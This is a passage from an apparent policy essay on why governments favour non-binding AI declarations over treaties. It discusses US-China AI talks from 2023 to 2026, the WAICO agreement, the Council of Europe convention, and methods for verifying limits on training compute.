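Britain is the clearest case against the explanation that governments choose declarations to avoid ratification by their legislatures. The House of Commons can hold up a treaty by voting against it, but the governing party has had a large majority there since July 2024. Britain has still not ratified the AI treaty it signed more than two years ago, although it joined two non-binding AI declarations in November 2026 alone. Canada's government has similar freedom to ratify.

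Treaties do not automatically become domestic law in Britain or Canada. If the convention requires a change in either country's law, ministers would normally want Parliament to pass it before they ratify. This might explain some of the delay, but the convention often lets a party rely on its existing law.

The European Parliament approved the convention with the support of 455 members, 72% of those who took part. That share would also have met the two-thirds majority the US Senate requires for treaties.

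China's absence from the convention is weak evidence about the role of ratification, because China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation. Its leaders could have almost any AI treaty approved at home, yet the AI texts they have joined alongside the United States are all non-binding.

Non-binding agreements have also become more common outside AI, according to most of the foreign officials and scholars whom Bradley and colleagues surveyed. Canada now makes hundreds a year, even though its Parliament does not have to approve treaties. Respondents attributed the growth to speed, flexibility, confidentiality and closer contact between regulators.

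Governments may still prefer non-binding agreements to avoid scrutiny, even when they have no reason to fear defeat. Britain's 2022 agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was a non-binding memorandum, so the 21-day rule did not apply, and a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry. In Switzerland, a parliamentary committee complained that soft law was gradually weakening parliament's rights. However, scrutiny seems a poor reason to avoid a treaty on AI, because a summit declaration attracts more publicity than most treaties.

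### Waiting for the United States

Defenders of the explanation can reply that other governments avoid treaties because they expect the United States not to ratify. The Paris climate agreement shows how this can work. A late draft said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets. American negotiators insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have needed approval from a hostile Congress. The change made a central promise non-binding for every developed country, not just the United States, though the agreement as a whole remained a treaty. No similar episode is known from the AI negotiations.

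Partners do not always accept a non-binding agreement. President Bush proposed one before the 2002 nuclear treaty with Russia, but President Putin wanted a firm American commitment and insisted on a binding agreement. The Senate, which had also asked for a treaty, approved it unanimously. Other states can also go ahead without the United States. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005, four years after Bush rejected it. The AI convention needs only five ratifications, none of which has to be American, and Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine could supply the four still missing.

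The reply is more persuasive for a treaty on frontier AI, which would achieve much less without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Other governments might reasonably decline to spend years negotiating a treaty that the United States would never ratify. But even if the Senate could approve treaties by simple majority, they would have the same reason to decline if the president did not want to submit one.

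## Rivalry between the United States and China, and the difficulty of checking promises

Congress aside, an American president might avoid an AI treaty for fear that China would break it and get ahead. That worry combines two of the nine explanations, rivalry and verification, which are each fairly weak alone but much stronger together.

### How the two explanations join

A government that fears falling behind will limit itself only if it believes its rival is keeping to the same limit. Rivalry need not prevent a treaty if each side can check what the other does. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Poor verification matters less when states are not rivals, because a state loses little if another one cheats.

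Checking can also be dangerous for the state that allows it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no arrangement meets both conditions. Even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating may show a rival where to strike, so both sides keep arming although both would be better off with a limit. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, one of their cases, inspectors needed wide access to look for banned weapons, but the same access could help the United States find and attack the country's leaders.

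Promises about frontier AI look hard to check, because an inspector confirming what a company was training would need close access to its code and model weights, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reports that the White House had recently accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, and that Anthropic had accused Beijing of using its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The US National Security Agency was meanwhile testing Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. Each government would worry about what the other's experts could learn or copy if it invited them into its data centres.

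Rivalry and the difficulty of verification explain the lack of limits on AI better than the lack of treaties. A state that cannot check its rival has almost as much reason to refuse a limit in a declaration as in a treaty, because in either case it would fall behind if it kept its word and its rival did not. If the two governments also leave their harmless agreements non-binding, there must be another reason besides rivalry and verification.

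### Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster CCTV, reports that they discussed the technology's risks and global governance. At the time, the US said its officials had also raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios that China used the meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States" and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. This is one side's view, but it shows that even talks about safety can raise suspicions of spying.

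In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no agreement. Each government reported the understanding in its own account of the meeting, and the two accounts matched on the main point. CCTV was still repeating that point in October 2026, after Biden had left office.

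The Lima statement is the closest the two governments have come to both putting a limit in writing. Neither can verify that the other is complying, because opening nuclear command systems to a rival would help that rival attack them. They could still make the promise because a government that let a machine decide on a nuclear launch would endanger itself first.

Before President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, American officials said they wanted to see whether to set up a channel of communication on AI. According to CCTV, the two presidents had a constructive exchange and agreed to begin a government dialogue. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said they had agreed on a channel only in principle. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that Washington promoted deals while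 Beijing promoted a doctrine. Accounts of why the AI talks resumed also differed. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of their dialogue by November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both had announced the channel but that the summit had brought no major breakthrough. Their accounts differed mostly in vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". CCTV still called the talks an AI dialogue and presented the new name as Trump's own.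 More seriously, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Commentators in both countries compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which was set up by a binding agreement. American and Soviet representatives signed that agreement, a memorandum, in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August. The memorandum took effect on signature without a Senate vote, and the United States published it in its treaty series. If Washington and Beijing have signed anything similar for AI, they have not made it public.

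An incident channel doesn't limit any capability or require inspectors, and each government decides what to report through it. So neither rivalry nor the difficulty of verification explains why the two presidents apparently settled for parallel announcements when more hostile governments had signed a binding text in 1963. Convenience is a likelier reason, since both sides will use the channel if they find it useful, and a legal duty to answer would add little.

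Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a second understanding, on military AI, and called it one of the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) gives a longer version of the same remark,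 in which he then rules out autonomy only for "major military actions". The first standard would require a person to approve every shot by an automated air-defence gun, while the second would let each army decide which actions are major.

More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. There also seems to be no matching Chinese text. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement but has a weaker basis, because it rests on one American official's television interview.

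### American opposition to global AI governance

The Trump administration has been much more hostile to international bodies than to talks with China. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel. At the UN's first AI governance dialogue that July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

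Meanwhile, most other governments were adding to the UN's work on military AI. In 2025 the secretary-general published a first report on the subject, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges about it in 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Rivalry explains part of this. A government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept a common limit, particularly when it can impose limits on its rival alone. The United States has used export controls on advanced chips to slow China's progress, and it tightened them again just before the Shenzhen meeting. But Kratsios objected to control by international bodies in general, and he would presumably have objected to a body made up only of American allies too. His objection is closer to the sovereignty-cost explanation. The United States will discuss AI accidents with China but would not join its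 allies in the Paris Declaration of November 2026, so it seems to mind outside supervision more than dealing with China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

While the United States was rejecting global bodies, China was founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members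 in November, and the United States is not among them.

The agreement is a treaty that states have to ratify. It enters into force after three ratifications, and a member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes (Magliveras 2026). It is therefore a second binding text on AI, alongside the Council of Europe's convention, though the two impose very different obligations.

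| | WAICO agreement | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| From first step to signature | One year (July 2025 to July 2026) | About five years (2019 to September 2024) |
| Signatories | 38 states by November 2026 | 20 states and the EU by October 2026 |
| Ratifications needed | Three | Five, including three Council of Europe members |
| First ratification | China, less than four months after signing | The EU, twenty months after signing |
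| Military AI | Outside the organisation's work | Outside the convention |
| Main duties | Pay contributions and take part in running the organisation | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI |

WAICO's functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building poorer countries' capacity, coordinating technical standards and governance rules, and encouraging open-source development. None of these functions would stop a member from training a model or subject its laboratories to inspection. A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day produce binding principles without a new treaty. That is possible but speculative, and binding principles would change what members had agreed to.

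Because the threshold for entry into force is low, WAICO could begin work with three members and a quorum of two. Magliveras calculates that a single vote could then carry a decision, but a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both, so one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

The agreement took a year, as did the OECD's Recommendation, so a treaty can be quick when it demands little. This treaty also had a sponsor that wanted it badly and offered to host the result. The Council of Europe's negotiators, by comparison, had to argue about companies and intelligence services, which suggests that disputed duties cause more of the delay than making an agreement binding does.

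WAICO is some evidence that states will accept a binding agreement when it creates an organisation but does not limit what they can do. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, an organisation with staff, a budget and a headquarters usually needs a treaty for practical reasons, such as owning property and protecting its employees from lawsuits. Second, few of the signatories are competing with China at the frontier of AI, so their membership shows little about how rivals behave.

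The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better precedent for rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it in 1957, during the Cold War, by ratifying its statute. Eleven years later, governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tasked the agency with checking that states without nuclear weapons were not making any. The two superpowers had bound themselves to the agency fairly easily, and the treaty's limits fell mainly on other countries.

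### What others would have to check

A treaty limiting frontier AI might cap the computing power used in training, forbid certain capabilities, or require tests before release. The parties would need information about hardware, training runs or deployed models to check compliance with any of these rules.

| What others would check | What they would want to know | What could help today | What a cheat could hide |
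|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | How many advanced chips a country has, and where | Satellite images, electricity use, sales and customs records, visits to data centres and chip factories | Smuggled chips, small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Whether anyone trained a model beyond the limit | Developers' records, interviews with staff, whistleblowers | A training run presented as ordinary use of a model, or split across several sites |
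| Deployed models | Whether the model in use passed its tests and kept its safeguards | Outside testing of released models | Models that only the developer or an army uses |

Hardware is the easiest of the three to check, because frontier training has needed a great deal of it. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 computing operations, and each chip carried out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed. A run at the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips could finish in a little over three months, but a site that size is hard to conceal. A developer hiding only 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years.

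Better algorithms reduce that margin. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. After two years at that rate, the same 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about a year. A fixed limit would soon permit what it was meant to prevent, so the parties would have to keep lowering it, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

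Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory and that developers keep records of each training run. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and test whether the recorded run would have produced the snapshots. Monitoring the chip supply chain would make it hard to build up a large untracked stock. The method could expose a false account of a run, but only on chips that have the snapshot feature and that inspectors know about.

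*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without its rival's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers require access, while tracking a chip's location or having it report its own use requires changes to hardware. The methods a state can use alone are best at finding large, undeclared facilities, but they reveal little about what happens inside a declared one.

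The most detailed assessment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for hope in the long run. It found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat every layer. But nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. On this evidence, states could already verify a rough ceiling on the number and size of known data centres, but could not yet confidentially verify what a rival was training in them.

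Trust in the hardware is a further problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese officials may see a device that reassures the American government as a tool for spying. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Lizzi Lee describes Chinese security officials who want American chips to be only a stopgap until China can supply its own. The more China relies on its own chips, the less a system built around Nvidia's would cover. Devices that both sides design and inspect might solve this, but the two countries' engineers would have to work together closely.

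### Treaties that bind without inspections

Governments can conclude a treaty without strong means of verification, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in 1972, and nearly every state has since joined. It forbids developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union ratified it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992.

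The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states sometimes make promises they cannot check, but also that relying on law alone is risky. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military value beside its nuclear arsenal. It therefore lost little by turning that decision into a treaty, even if others cheated. Few officials in Washington or Beijing consider frontier AI so dispensable.

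Governments later tried to add inspections and failed for the reason that Coe and Vaynman would expect. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to the convention. It argued that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Biology resembles AI in this respect, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and its owner has legitimate secrets in either case. (In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would help to enforce the convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". A day later Kratsios rejected international control of AI itself.)

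Human-rights treaties are another counterexample. Most states have accepted binding duties not to torture or arbitrarily imprison people, even though the UN committees that oversee these duties depend heavily on governments' own reports. Compliance is often poor. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) studied 166 countries and found that those that had ratified did not reliably behave better than the rest. But a government that tortures its own citizens gains no military lead over the other parties, so the others can comply without fear of falling behind.

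Both examples suggest that the difficulty of verification is not a complete explanation. States accept binding limits without reliable checks when the forbidden activity seems to have little value or when another state's cheating does not threaten them, but a limit on frontier AI would meet neither condition.

The 1963 test ban shows how rivals can reach a treaty even when promises are hard to check. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on inspections to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The 1972 agreement that froze the number of their missile launchers also limited what could be observed, since satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside. An AI treaty designed this way would begin with large data centres. It would miss much of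 what matters, as the test ban did by leaving out underground tests, which continued for decades.

### The value of a treaty when detection is weak

Under Guzman and Meyer's loss-avoidance argument, a treaty can be worth having even when violations are hard to detect. Poor detection weakens deterrence, but the parties also lose less to penalties, because penalties rarely follow a violation.

Suppose rivals detect only one violation in five, and the penalties are the same as in the earlier example (1 under soft law and 8 under a treaty). Suppose also that the treaty lowers the chance of a violation only from 40% to 38%. If a violation causes a joint loss of 10, the expected loss, including penalties, is about 4.1 under soft law and 4.4 under the treaty, so soft law is slightly better. If a violation causes a joint loss of 100, the expected loss is about 40.1 under soft law and 38.6 under the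 treaty, so the treaty is better.

This calculation adds the parties' losses together, but Washington and Beijing each worry most about who would bear them. If China secretly broke a limit and the United States kept it, the combined loss might be modest but fall mostly on the United States. A treaty could make this worse if one government felt more bound by the law than the other, or if signing it made officials less watchful. Each government might therefore refuse a treaty that would make the two of them safer on average.

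Weak checks can be enough for a modest treaty, because a party only needs to catch breaches large enough to change the balance of power before it can respond. Occasional inspections might be adequate if hidden chips could give a rival only a few weeks' lead, but almost no system would be good enough if the lead could be decisive. Governments do not know how large that lead could be, and rapid progress gives them reason to fear a decisive one.

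### Rivalry and shared danger

The pessimistic view is that the AI race rules out a binding agreement. Each government thinks leadership in AI will bring military and economic power, and each is testing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. As Axios observed, this makes it hard for either to call for restraint. In November 2026, the United States tightened chip controls days before the two presidents agreed on guardrails, which fits this view fairly well.

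Rivalry does not rule out agreements about shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the test ban two months after that. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

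Rivalry also does not easily explain why American allies made no binding promises to one another in the Hiroshima code or at Seoul. Most of these countries have no frontier developer and would have given up very little, which weakens the argument that limits on allies alone would give China the lead.

Fear of AI has already influenced both governments somewhat. Two of the specialists whom DigiChina asked say the limited release of Mythos helped put AI on the agenda in Beijing in May. Lee says Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, escalation and crisis communication. Paul Triolo, the other specialist, argues that Washington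 should at least consider including China in arrangements to protect critical infrastructure.

Accidents are a second source of common interest. CCTV cites a CNN report from September 2026 that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence. The same programme quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, as saying that the superpowers could cooperate to prevent nuclear war in the 1950s because neither wanted it, and that likewise no country now wants AI to take over.

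Hinton's argument is strongest where a state would mainly endanger itself by breaking a rule. A government has its own reasons to prevent its models from escaping human control, so a treaty on that danger would need fewer inspectors than a treaty on cyberweapons. The argument is weaker if leaders disagree about the risk. An official who thinks careful engineering can prevent a takeover will see limiting training as giving up power, and will suspect that a rival who proposes a limit has fallen behind.

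A crisis could make that official change course, but the Cold War suggests how far the change might go. The first agreements after the Cuban missile crisis covered communication and the kinds of nuclear test that outsiders could detect. Limits on the superpowers' main missiles came only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers and satellites could count launchers. By late 2026, the AI talks were near the start of that sequence. They had produced a communication channel and some statements about human control, but no binding texts like those of 1963.

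A crisis might also make agreement harder. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the victim might not believe it was an accident, and the two governments could end up accelerating their military programmes. Much would depend on whether they had already prepared inspectors and monitoring devices, which take longer to put in place than the few days in which a disaster can create political will. Without them, the two governments could only make a promise they could not check, or make none.
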